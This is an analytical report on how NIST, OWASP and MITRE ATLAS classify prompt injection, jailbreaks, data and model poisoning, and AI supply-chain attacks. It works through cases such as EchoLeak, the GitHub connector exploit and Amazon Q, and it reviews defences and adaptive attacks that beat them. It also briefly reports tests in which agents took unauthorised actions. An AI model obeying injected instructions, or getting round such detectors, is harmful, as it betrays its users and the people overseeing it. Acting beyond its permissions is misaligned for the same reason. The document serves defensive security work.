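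An attack on integrity makes the system work against its purpose and in the attacker's interest. A planted instruction can make a chatbot summarise a source wrongly or hide it. The diverted payment in the accounts department is also an integrity attack, as is an email that tells an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, which lets the attack spread like a worm.

Privacy attacks obtain information that the attacker has no right to see. For example, an assistant built into an email program might forward messages to an outsider. In one proof of concept, the attacker had no access to stored data, but the injected instruction made the model coax the user into giving their name, which the model then leaked.

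The fourth goal, misuse enablement, is specific to generative AI. The attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, for example to obtain harmful text. The catalogue's index lists direct attacks under all four goals but indirect injection only under availability, integrity and privacy. That is a sensible default, since someone who wants forbidden output will normally ask the system for it directly. It may not suit agents, because an outsider could send an email that makes someone else's agent do the forbidden work.

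NISTAML.015 identifies how an attack arrived but not the damage it did, because the number appears under three goals. An incident handler therefore has to record the goal as well.

### A jailbreak by the system's own user

If a member of the public talks a shop's chatbot into writing something the shop has forbidden, Vassilev and colleagues would call this a jailbreak and therefore a direct prompting attack. OWASP's 2025 edition calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection. MITRE gives jailbreaking a separate number but describes it as a carefully crafted prompt injection. NIST's Generative AI Profile discusses jailbreaking in its section on dangerous, violent or hateful content.

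The argument for separating jailbreaking from prompt injection is that they have different victims. In a jailbreak, the user gets what they asked for and the operator or the public bears the harm, whereas in an indirect injection the user may lose money because of a stranger's instruction. Vassilev and colleagues make the distinction a little less clear by listing jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, since a third party can use the same tricks to displace the system prompt. There, "jailbreaking" refers to a method, while elsewhere in their catalogue it refers to a purpose.

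The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters when reading a developer's test results. A jailbreak test usually measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. A request to pay a supplier is not harmful in itself, so a model that does very well on this test could still make a payment requested by the wrong person. An accounts department needs a separate measurement of how often the model obeys such instructions.

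### A web page that misinforms without giving instructions

Suppose the assistant looks up a supplier's website and finds a false statement that the company has closed its old bank account and uses another one. The page contains no command, but the assistant treats the statement as fact and drafts a payment to the wrong account.

ATLAS's definition does not clearly cover a page that misleads a model with a false statement, because such a statement is not obviously a malicious prompt. OWASP's LLM01 is broad enough to include such a page, but it would then also include almost any error that a model picks up from a bad source. ASI01 would cover the page if somebody planted it to change the agent's decisions. Vassilev and colleagues also come close to including this case. The indirect injection techniques they describe include planting documents in a retrieval database to produce a chosen answer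 to a chosen question, and such a document can work by making a claim, without giving the model any instructions.

The misleading page is better treated as a separate problem, even though the payment is misdirected in the same way. A human clerk could be fooled by the same page, and nobody would say the clerk had followed an unauthorised instruction. A filter that looks for commands in retrieved text will find none here, so the assistant needs a second source, such as the company's own supplier record, and a rule for which source takes precedence.

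### An instruction the user would have approved

Suppliers' emails often contain instructions, most of them welcome. If a supplier writes "please quote our reference on the payment" and the assistant does so, a third party's text has changed the system's behaviour. This is not an attack by the goals in Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue, because the assistant has done its job. Nor is it an attack under ATLAS, because there is no adversary. Under LLM01, whether it counts as prompt injection depends on what the developer intended, and the developer may never have thought about payment references.

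The difficulty becomes serious when a company receives a request to pay a supplier through a new bank account. An honest supplier that has changed banks and a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can send the same sentence, so a definition based only on the text cannot distinguish them. The difference is whether the sender is entitled to make the request, which is why a careful accounts department telephones the supplier on a number it already has.

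A test that counts every instruction in outside content as an attack will reward a model for ignoring legitimate requests. Deployers who want an assistant to handle correspondence should check whether their tests do this. It would also help to decide in advance which requests a supplier may make by email and which need a person's confirmation.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using the user's email and files. An outsider could send a user an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email into the model's input and then send confidential material to an outside server. The user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own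 servers and said that no customers had been affected.

EchoLeak is clearly an indirect prompt injection intended to violate privacy. It also matches a more specific entry in Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue, NISTAML.039, which covers compromising connected resources. OWASP cites it under ASI01, a slightly loose fit because Copilot was answering a question and had no long task for an attacker to redirect. The category fits if an agent's goal includes whatever the user has just asked for.

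EchoLeak also involved three risks on OWASP's other list, which covers LLM applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order, with prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and improper output handling last. In EchoLeak, the model followed a stranger's instruction, and the application then allowed data to leave in the reply. Fixing either flaw could have prevented the leak, so an incident report that recorded only "prompt injection" would omit a flaw the engineers needed to know about. Anyone who adds up incidents across categories also risks counting EchoLeak three or four times.

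### The dispute over SQL injection

Vassilev and colleagues trace prompt injection to the mixing of data and instructions, and call the flaw "similar" to the one behind SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards that comparison as dangerous. David C, its technical director for platforms research, set out the objection in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that many security professionals with web experience assume the two are alike, and he fears that this will undermine their defences.

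David C grants that prompt injection looks like SQL injection, but a database engine processes instructions and data differently, which is why parameterized queries work. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Programmers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or they can mark certain passages as data, but in David C's view they are then adding a distinction that the technology itself does not have.

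He instead compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which someone without privileges tricks a program that has them into acting on their behalf. The invoice assistant fits this description because it can reach the accounting system and a supplier cannot. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so a company can only reduce the risk, not eliminate it.

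These views call for different responses. If prompt injection is similar to SQL injection, researchers should look for a model or an input format that keeps instructions and data apart, and a company could reasonably treat each successful attack as a bug and wait for a proper fix. If the model is a confusable deputy, the company should not wait. It should assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and use ordinary software to limit the consequences. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model, and he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

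The two camps disagree mainly over whether a lasting fix could exist, and their practical advice is similar. Vassilev and colleagues also state that current mitigations do not give full protection, and suggest that designers assume injection will happen wherever a model reads untrusted text. OWASP's project leads, quoted by HackerDNA, are blunter: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

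A model that predicts tokens can still learn to treat text differently according to its source, if training makes the source matter enough. Ye and colleagues found that today's models judge a speaker largely by style, but better training might change that. Training only lowers the rate of failure, though, whereas a parameterized query rules out SQL injection. David C writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

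The supplier's email gives a stronger reason to prefer the NCSC's view. A database never needs to run a customer's surname as a command, so programmers lose nothing by preventing it, but the accounts department wants the assistant to act on some of what suppliers ask. Even if instructions could be perfectly separated from data, the company would still have to decide whose requests the assistant should act on, and for which actions. David C repeats a simple rule from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the developer whose 2022 post popularised the term "prompt injection". The rule is that when a model processes a party's information, its privileges should drop to that party's.

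He also worries that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had connected databases to a great many websites without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. Companies are now adding generative AI to most of their software in the same way. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that recorded incidents were relatively few in August 2026, when OWASP ranked the attack first for the third edition running.

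### Why a hijacked agent is not a "control incident"

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) counts a hijacked agent's actions as instructed. If a hidden sentence prompts an agent to make a payment, that payment therefore falls outside the document's definition of a control incident.

Prompt injection already falls under cybersecurity incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish these incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. NIST had proposed much the same division in slides from May 2026. One group, "AI Under Attack", contained prompt injection, model theft and data poisoning. The other contained harm from misuse or malfunction where nobody has compromised the system's security.

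Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* defends the separation, arguing that different causes may need different investigations even when the results look alike. It cites July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs, with no outsider directing them. The tests show why someone would want a name for such events, but the figure does not describe ordinary products because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

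After an injection, investigators want to find the message, its sender and anyone else who received it. After an uninstructed action, they want to know what in the agent's training or task produced it. The agencies' advice on recovery reflects this difference. National Law Review reports that the agencies ask developers to recover from incidents during training without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. That advice would not address the cause of an incident triggered by a stranger's email.

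Critics object mainly on behalf of companies that use agents made by others. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, calls the definition a blind spot. It counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four leading developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. The guidance mainly addresses training and evaluating agents, and none of the affected organisations was doing either. The complaint that the guidance neglects such organisations is fair, but the agents in these cases acted on their own, so adding prompt injection to the definition would not have helped the victims.

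A more telling criticism is that the distinction is hard to apply when an incident happens, because nobody usually knows the agent's intent. Investigators have only an account, its permissions and a log of actions. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises this argument from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust. The company sells identity security and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised a similar concern. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they warned that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection at all, so a search of the logs for a hidden sentence could find nothing.

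The wording also doesn't address text written by someone who is neither the agent's operator nor an adversary, such as a software project's installation notes that include an instruction to switch off a security check. If an agent reads the notes and switches off the check, the definition, read literally, makes the action uninstructed and the event a control incident, although third-party text caused it, just as in an injection. OWASP's 2025 wording would have allowed people to call it an accidental prompt injection. The classification depends on the intent of the notes' author, which the investigator may never learn.

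Deployers can still use the practices themselves. Narrow access, a short list of permitted network addresses and a quick way to stop an agent all limit the damage, whoever instructed it. The definition will matter more in legal documents. National Law Review expects it to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. A vendor that has promised to report "SI control incidents" could leave a hijacked invoice assistant unreported without breaking that promise. A customer's contract should therefore also require notice of cybersecurity incidents and define them to include prompt injection.

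## How the frameworks classify supply-chain attacks and third-party data

The frameworks describe prompt injection in roughly compatible ways, but they start from different problems on supply chains. NIST's two main texts on generative AI each have a section about components from outside the organisation. One section covers unvetted suppliers and untraceable faults, while the other covers attackers who tamper with training data or models. A company could deal with everything in the first section and still install a model with a backdoor.

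### Unvetted components and untraceable faults

The Generative AI Profile (2024) of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* lists twelve risks for systems that produce text and images. The last, "Value Chain and Component Integration", concerns the series of organisations that contribute data, models and software to a finished product. One of them may have obtained a dataset, pre-trained model or software library improperly, or failed to vet it. People further down the chain then cannot see what they are using or hold anyone responsible for it.

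Ordinary software has this problem too, but NIST expects generative AI to make it worse, partly because of the volume of training data. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, are so difficult to train that many products reuse the same few. Companies also build them into many other devices and services.

If the invoice assistant starts misreading totals on invoices in euros, the cause could be the base model, the company's fine-tuning, the library that extracts text from PDF files or the accounting connector, and each supplier can plausibly blame another. NIST has this kind of fault in mind, and it can occur without an attacker. The Profile's example of an error in a third-party component is wrong labels in the test datasets that people use to compare models. The labeling errors are accidental, but they make the comparisons less reliable.

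NIST covers deliberate tampering three sections earlier, under Information Security, next to prompt injection. It defines data poisoning as an adversary compromising a training dataset to manipulate a model's outputs or operation. The section does not define model poisoning separately, but one sentence mentions malicious tampering with "data or parts of the model".

A footnote suggests one way to group the twelve risks, with the value chain under malfunctions and information security under misuse by people. It adds that some risks cut across the groups. A downloaded model with a planted backdoor is one example, because someone tampered with it and the organization that downloaded it failed to vet it.

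This split affects anyone who uses the Profile as a to-do list, since NIST tags each suggested action with the risks it addresses. Some actions on suppliers have both the Information Security and Value Chain tags. The action on contracts, which includes writing security requirements into them, has the Information Security tag but not the Value Chain tag, so a purchasing manager who filtered the list by Value Chain would miss it.

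### Tampering with data and with models

Vassilev and colleagues start from the attacker, and their catalogue has a class for supply-chain attacks, NISTAML.05. AI systems inherit the weaknesses of other software, such as dependence on third-party packages, and also depend on collected data, other people's models and plugins. Vassilev and colleagues consider all of these risks critical but classify only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. For the rest, they recommend existing software supply-chain practices, extended with records of where the data, models and plugins came from.

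The remaining attacks are data poisoning, where the adversary controls part of the training data, and model poisoning, where the adversary controls the model itself, typically by offering a malicious one for others to build on.

The catalogue also names two effects on the finished model, either of which can come from bad data or a bad model. Backdoor poisoning gives the model a backdoor, which an odd phrase in the payment reference might trigger in the accounts department. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on a small number of chosen inputs, such as invoices from one supplier.

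The chapter on supply-chain attacks discusses both data poisoning and model poisoning, but the index lists only model poisoning (NISTAML.051) under NISTAML.05. It classifies data poisoning (NISTAML.013) by the damage it does, under availability and integrity. A company that searched its incident records for NISTAML.05 would therefore find a backdoored model but miss a poisoned dataset. Model poisoning also has two other numbers, NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.026, in the predictive AI half of the catalogue.

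Because the class covers only statistical attacks, the company's one downloaded model raises two separate questions. A model file can contain ordinary program code as well as weights. According to HackerDNA, files in the pickle format, a common way of saving Python objects, can execute arbitrary code when loaded. The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues classifies malicious code in a model file as a conventional software problem, and a vulnerability scan may catch it. If the harm is in the weights, it is model poisoning, and nobody can read weights the way they read source code. The catalogue cites theoretical work on backdoors that would be undetectable in principle, though nobody has yet shown that they are practical.

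The boundary is harder to see with compressed models. Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a model appeared harmless at full precision but became harmful after quantization with widely used methods. If the company tested the published version and then deployed a compressed copy, it would have learned little from those tests about the model that handles the invoices. This case belongs with model poisoning, even though the company quantized the model itself.

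### OWASP's two entries and MITRE's longer list

OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications splits supply-chain attacks and third-party data between two entries. LLM04, Supply Chain, covers third-party models and datasets, the small adapter files that adjust a larger model, the pipelines that convert models between formats, and the software that serves models. LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning, applies when an adversary corrupts data or a model so that the harmful behaviour is, in HackerDNA's paraphrase, "baked in rather than injected at runtime".

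LLM04 concerns where a component came from, and LLM05 concerns what somebody did to it, so a backdoored model from a public sharing site falls under both. In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* notes that the poisoning entry discusses some of the same risks. The 2025 entry also covers outdated components, which attackers can exploit even if nobody has tampered with them. Such components fall outside NISTAML.05.

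OWASP's 2026 entry includes another attack that exploits no weakness in anyone's data or weights, which it calls slopsquatting. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist but have plausible names. Attackers register those names in advance, so a developer who follows the recommendation installs malicious code. Under NIST's Generative AI Profile, the invented name would count as confabulation, NIST's word for confident false output, and the malicious package as a value-chain problem. That description is reasonable but would not lead anyone to look for an attacker.

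MITRE's ATLAS has the widest definition of a supply-chain attack. Its *AI Supply Chain Compromise* technique (AML.T0010) covers adversaries who gain initial access to a system by compromising hardware, data and its annotations, the AI software, or the model. MITRE adds that the attacker sometimes needs a second form of access to complete the attack. For example, a backdoored model in an accounts department might behave normally until it receives an invoice containing the trigger, which the attacker could send like any other invoice. The trigger could be a harmless-looking phrase with no instruction in it, so a filter that looks for injected commands would miss it.

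MITRE ATLAS also has narrower entries. One of them, *Data* (AML.T0010.002), covers large public datasets and outside labelling services, whose labels an adversary could alter. The malicious data may be poisoned or contain conventional malware, which Vassilev and colleagues would leave to ordinary software security.

In MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* (AML.T0109), an adversary publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it and then pushes out a malicious update. MITRE reasons that organisations often examine a dependency most closely when they first consider it. The entry covers agents' tools as well as models and datasets. For the invoice assistant, approving the accounting connector once gives little assurance that the version running a year later is safe.

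### Third-party text that arrives while the system runs

An agent's supply chain can keep changing after a company installs the agent. OWASP's agent list covers this risk under ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which announced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explained the entry by how easily attackers could poison "runtime components" in systems built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors, and on protocols through which agents exchange messages.

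Tool descriptions are the clearest example of such a component. A connector supplies a short description of each of its tools, and the application copies that text into the model's input so that the model can choose between them. The clerk who uses the assistant normally never sees it. A malicious developer could put an instruction to the model in the description and keep the code harmless, so a code scan would find nothing. Because the connector can supply new descriptions later, a reviewer who read the first version may not have seen the current one.

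A connector with a malicious tool description is both a supply-chain attack and a prompt injection, and the schemes differ in which aspect they record. Vassilev and colleagues mention plugins among the new dependencies of AI systems but have no class for malicious ones. One of their main distinctions is between attacks on training and attacks on a deployed model. A malicious tool description targets a deployed model, so it would count as indirect prompt injection. ASI04 and ATLAS treat the connector as a supplied component.

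A similar disagreement arises over poisoned document stores, where an adversary plants a document in the collection that an application searches. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues restricts "poisoning" to the training stage, but the same catalogue lists "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique of indirect injection.

OWASP, by contrast, has broadened its data poisoning category. According to Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, the 2023 edition treated it as a training risk, and the 2025 edition extended it to retrieval from external sources. HackerDNA describes the 2026 edition as still covering retrieval, along with the creation of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system uses to find passages with similar meanings. A separate category, LLM09 (Vector and Embedding Weaknesses), covers attacks on the search itself, some of which work even when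 the retrieved text contains nothing malicious.

The argument for NIST's distinction is that the repairs differ. HackerDNA stresses that nobody can patch a poisoned model, so the owner has to revalidate the data, retrain or replace the model. A company that finds a bad document can delete it and rebuild the index. OWASP's grouping also has merit. A planted document, like bad training data, can go unnoticed and affect many later requests from people who had no part in adding it, and it is best checked before it is added. NIST's classification seems more useful for cleaning up after an attack, and OWASP's for deciding what to let into a collection.

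The invoice assistant shows that the classification of an attack can change over time. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden sentence. When the assistant first reads the invoice, every scheme would classify the attack as indirect prompt injection. Once the company files the invoice in the archive that the assistant searches, OWASP can call it data poisoning, while Vassilev and colleagues still call it indirect injection. If the company fine-tunes its model on the archive the next year, the unchanged file becomes training data, and every scheme would call it data poisoning.

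Even at that last stage, it is debatable whether this is a supply-chain attack. The company compiled the dataset itself, so there is no dataset supplier to assess, but the documents came from dozens of outsiders.

### The GitHub connector and Amazon Q

Two incidents from 2025 test the categories better than invented cases do.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents that used GitHub's MCP connector. GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone with an account can normally post an issue (a comment or bug report) on a public one. The researchers, who targeted their own accounts, put instructions in such an issue. When a user asked an agent to look through the project's issues, the agent read the planted text and copied information from the user's private repositories into a public one. GitHub's connector worked as designed,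 and nobody had altered its code.

In July 2025 an outsider got a malicious prompt into the public source code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for the editor VS Code. The prompt told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped it to users in version 1.84.0 of the extension, then withdrew and replaced that version. The company said that an error in the inserted code had stopped it from running and that no customers' resources had been affected.

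In the everyday sense, the Amazon Q incident was the supply-chain attack, since customers received hostile content in an official update from a supplier they trusted. The GitHub demonstration was an indirect prompt injection. But Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the GitHub exploit as their example of ASI04 and classify Amazon Q under ASI02, Tool Misuse.

Both choices are defensible. A planted issue is a bad component if whatever a connector returns at run time counts as a component. The Amazon Q prompt was meant to make an agent use legitimate tools destructively, which is exactly what ASI02 describes. The announcement also gives at most one example for each entry, so it doesn't rule out a second label. Still, these examples suggest a meaning of "supply chain" that is close to the opposite of what a purchasing department means by it.

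The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues has no category that fits the Amazon Q attack well. The outsider did not change training data or weights, was not the system's user, and did not edit an outside document that the model read. The glossary includes an attacker capability called source code control, but it refers to the code of a machine-learning algorithm and is not among the four capabilities listed for generative AI. The attack can still be treated as an ordinary compromise of a software project, which the catalogue leaves to existing practice. However, existing practice would look for malicious code, and the most dangerous part of this attack was a paragraph of English.

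In ATLAS, the Amazon Q attack falls under compromise of the AI software stack. It doesn't match MITRE's rug pull entry, in which the adversary publishes the component, because Amazon was an honest publisher whose project someone else had compromised.

### Six cases

The table applies each scheme's definitions to six cases. Only the announcement of OWASP's agent list names the GitHub and Amazon Q incidents, so the other entries are interpretations of the definitions, and some are debatable.

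| Case | Generative AI Profile | Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP list for language models | OWASP list for agents | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training set | Information Security; also Value Chain if nobody vetted the data | Data poisoning (.013) | LLM05; also LLM04 if a third party supplied it | No obvious entry | Supply Chain Compromise: Data |
| Backdoored model | Value Chain; Information Security for the tampering | Model poisoning (.051) | LLM04 and LLM05 | ASI04 at a stretch | Supply Chain Compromise, through a poisoned model |
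| Poisoned document store | Information Security if the document contains instructions; otherwise no clear answer | Indirect prompt injection (.015) | LLM05; LLM01 or LLM09, depending on the method | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | RAG Poisoning |
| Malicious tool description | Value Chain and Information Security | Indirect prompt injection (.015); no class for plugins | LLM04 and LLM01 | ASI04 | Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool |
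| GitHub connector exploit | Information Security | Indirect prompt injection (.015), compromising connected resources (.039) | LLM01 | ASI04 in the announcement; ASI01 by its definition | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect |
| Amazon Q | Value Chain and Information Security | No class | LLM04 and LLM01 | ASI02 in the announcement; ASI04 by its definition | Supply Chain Compromise, through software |

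The frameworks' classifications are most similar for backdoored models. People had this case in mind when they started writing about AI supply chains, and it involves a component that one party made, another downloaded and a third tampered with. The classifications vary more as cases become less like this one.

The schemes disagree largely because they sort by different things. NIST's Profile groups risks by the kind of harm or failure, while Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of the system's life and what the attacker controls. OWASP's lists rank weaknesses that builders should fix, and ATLAS catalogues the steps of an intrusion. Because an intrusion has several steps, one incident commonly maps to three or four ATLAS techniques. Teams that expect a single category will find this frustrating, but assigning only one to the Amazon Q incident would leave out either the update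 or the prompt.

Two of the gaps matter more than the overlaps. The first is a planted document that contains a false statement, such as a lie about a supplier's bank account, but no instruction. The Profile defines data poisoning as an attack on a training dataset and indirect injection as placing prompts in data, so neither definition covers such a document. The second is the Amazon Q attack, which has no identifier in the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues. Other government guidance, including NIST's planned control overlays, uses the catalogue's identifiers to link attacks to measures, so later documents could omit this attack unintentionally.

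For its own records, a company would find it more practical to note who supplied an item, when the system read it, and whether the company can remove it than to argue over the label. Someone can use those facts later to work out the category in any of the five schemes. The label alone doesn't provide them, since "LLM05" could mean a bad document that takes a minute to delete or a model that the company has to replace.

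### The invoice that nobody checks

Companies tend to divide work the way the frameworks do. At the kitchen-equipment company, procurement staff handle suppliers. They checked the connector developer's licence terms and security record before the company bought the connector, and they would do the same for a model or a dataset. Application engineers handle inputs, deciding what goes into the model's context and how the application treats what the clerks type.

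Suppose a steel supplier sends a company an invoice containing a hidden instruction. Procurement approved the supplier years ago because it delivers on time and has a verified bank account. It has never sold the company software, so nobody had reason to send it a security questionnaire. The engineers know that the invoice comes from an approved supplier and passes through the company's own mail system, so they may well treat it as internal data. Procurement and engineering can each believe that the other has dealt with the risk.

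The word "supplier" adds to the confusion, because a manager who reads that the company has a supply-chain risk programme could easily assume that it covers what suppliers send. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile recommends an AI software bill of materials, which is a list of components. It would include the model, the packages and the connector, but not the steel merchant's invoices, because they are not components.

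Approval can even increase the danger. A fraudster who takes over the steel merchant's mailbox can send messages as an approved sender. If the application applies fewer checks to approved senders, the merchant's good reviews help the fraudster's messages get through.

The connector's tool descriptions can also be overlooked. Procurement approved the connector as a product, and the engineers regard the descriptions as part of it. Neither team thinks of them as text written by a third party, although the model reads them alongside the clerk's request.

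One remedy is to organize the list by text source instead of by supplier. HackerDNA advises testers to begin by listing everything that enters the model's context, and treats anything on the list that an outsider can write to as an entry point for injection. The company could also name a responsible employee on each line. The engineers would take the tool descriptions. The head of accounts may be the best choice for the invoices, because they know what suppliers normally ask for and would be suspicious of a request to change bank details whether it came through the assistant or by post.

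## Training, filtering and detection against injected instructions

Once a company has listed every text that outsiders can write into its assistant's input, it can try to stop the model from obeying instructions in those texts. Vassilev and colleagues describe several methods. Developers can train the model to rank instructions by their source, and deployers can mark untrusted passages, filter them before the model reads them, or have a second model look for attacks. OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection also recommends filtering, and separating and labelling outside content. These measures lower the attack success rate in many tests, but researchers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence have usually beaten it.

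### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The usual order is the system prompt first, then the user's message, then emails, web pages and tool results. The developer collects training examples in which text from a low-ranked source conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, such as a web page containing an instruction to ignore the user's request, and rewards responses that still carry out the request.

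Ranking instructions by source works best when two instructions conflict. If a clerk asks an assistant to summarize an invoice and the invoice contains an instruction to delete the assistant's records, the clerk's request takes priority. But an invoice can also contain a request that conflicts with nothing. For example, the clerk may ask the assistant to process an invoice that requests payment into a new account, when no higher-ranked instruction mentions accounts. The ranking does not settle what the clerk would have wanted, so the assistant has to work it out.

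Vassilev and colleagues also mention fine-tuning a model for one task. A model trained only to extract the date, total and supplier number from an invoice has less general ability for an attacker to redirect, but the company would need something else to answer suppliers' questions.

### Marking untrusted text

Marking requires no change to the model, so any deployer can try it. The simplest version puts untrusted text, such as a supplier's email, inside tags and adds a line to the system prompt identifying the tagged text as data. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined two published techniques meant to keep the model on the user's task. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special delimiters and instructs the model to treat the two differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads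 the request last.

Both techniques cost only some extra text in each input. Like role labels, they have only the effect that the model's training gives them.

### Filtering the input

A filter changes or blocks text before the model reads it. Vassilev and colleagues list filters that remove instructions from third-party data, which would help with most of the attacks an accounts department worries about. But a filter that also removes welcome requests, such as one to quote a payment reference, would make the assistant less useful, and a filter that keeps them must distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

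Other filters paraphrase the text or split it into different tokens, so that wording an attacker tuned for one model may stop working. Vassilev and colleagues warn that these methods can be expensive or make the model perform worse. Paraphrasing seems particularly unsuitable for invoices, where a changed digit in an account number could misdirect a payment even if there is no attacker.

Keyword checks look for known phrases. Perplexity checks measure how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. They can catch the odd strings of characters that some automated attacks produce, but a fluent sentence in ordinary business English would pass. SmoothLLM, a defence designed for direct attacks, runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers. This requires several queries instead of one and may lower the quality of the answer.

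Text-only filters also miss instructions that arrive in an image or a recording. OWASP widened its prompt injection entry in 2026 to cover these cross-modal attacks, according to Invicti (2026), a security software company. If the invoice assistant reads scanned invoices as pictures, a text filter in front of it has no text to check.

### Detecting attacks with a second model

A detector is a separate model that classifies the main model's input, output or both as safe or unsafe. If it classifies something as unsafe, the application shows a standard refusal instead of the answer. Nasr and colleagues write that developers usually build a detector by fine-tuning BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on harmless prompts and known attacks. A company can add a detector without changing its main model, and can use one detector to protect several applications.

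Two more recent designs do not try to recognise attacks by their wording:

- Data Sentinel gives a detector model a small test before the real work starts. It asks the model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the text has probably diverted it, and the application treats the text as unsafe.
- MELON runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the agent tries to make the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user.

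MELON neatly flags a payment as suspicious if the assistant would make it regardless of what the clerk asked, but the company has to pay for a second run to check this.

Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can target the detector as well as the model it guards, and that the two may fail on the same inputs. If their failures were independent, a detector that missed one attack in ten would cut successful attacks to a tenth. But if both models were trained on similar text, an attack worded like a routine request may get past both. The detector would then mostly catch attacks that the assistant would have resisted anyway.

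There is also a theoretical reason to doubt detectors. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist who also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly. Adding a detector therefore moves the problem to another model without making it easier. They also cite a proof that unusual inputs cannot be detected reliably when they overlap with normal ones. These results come from work on classifiers, so they do not transfer exactly to prompt injection. Still, requests to change bank details overlap in this way, because they can be either legitimate or malicious.

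### Twelve published defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in October 2025. Two mainly target jailbreaks and the rest prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that those results came from fixed sets of old attacks, or from general-purpose automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

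The researchers attacked each defence with whichever method they expected to work best, including automated search, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding its successes) and human attackers. The attack success rate was above 90% for most defences. Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with simulated tools and some of the data those tools return contains injected instructions. For the jailbreak defences, they used HarmBench, which tests whether models produce harmful content.

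| Type of defence | Number | Tests and models | Success rate of adaptive attacks | Cost to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and marking | 3 | AgentDojo; HarmBench for one | Above 95% for the two injection defences, up to 98% for the jailbreak defence | Longer inputs |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | AgentDojo; HarmBench; a test of whether the model outputs a fixed phrase | 96% to 100% | None at run time |
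| Detectors | 4 | Injection tests, with Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Google's Model Armor | Above 90% for three, 71% for one | More false alarms than other defences |
| Checks with hidden information | 2 | OpenPromptInjection tasks for Data Sentinel; MELON on Llama 3.3 70B | 76% to 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case | An extra check or a second run |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, marking reduced the success rate to as low as 1%, and the reported rate for one of the trained models was 2%. The same defences failed against at least 95% of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues also found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the prompting defences, so attackers apparently did not need to change their methods to get past them.

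Detectors failed partly because many successful injections did not look harmful or openly contradict the user. Lowering a detector's threshold would catch more of them but also block more genuine documents. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either. Even so, Nasr and colleagues consider detectors worth using because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

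The human part of the study was an online competition with more than 500 participants. Together, they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

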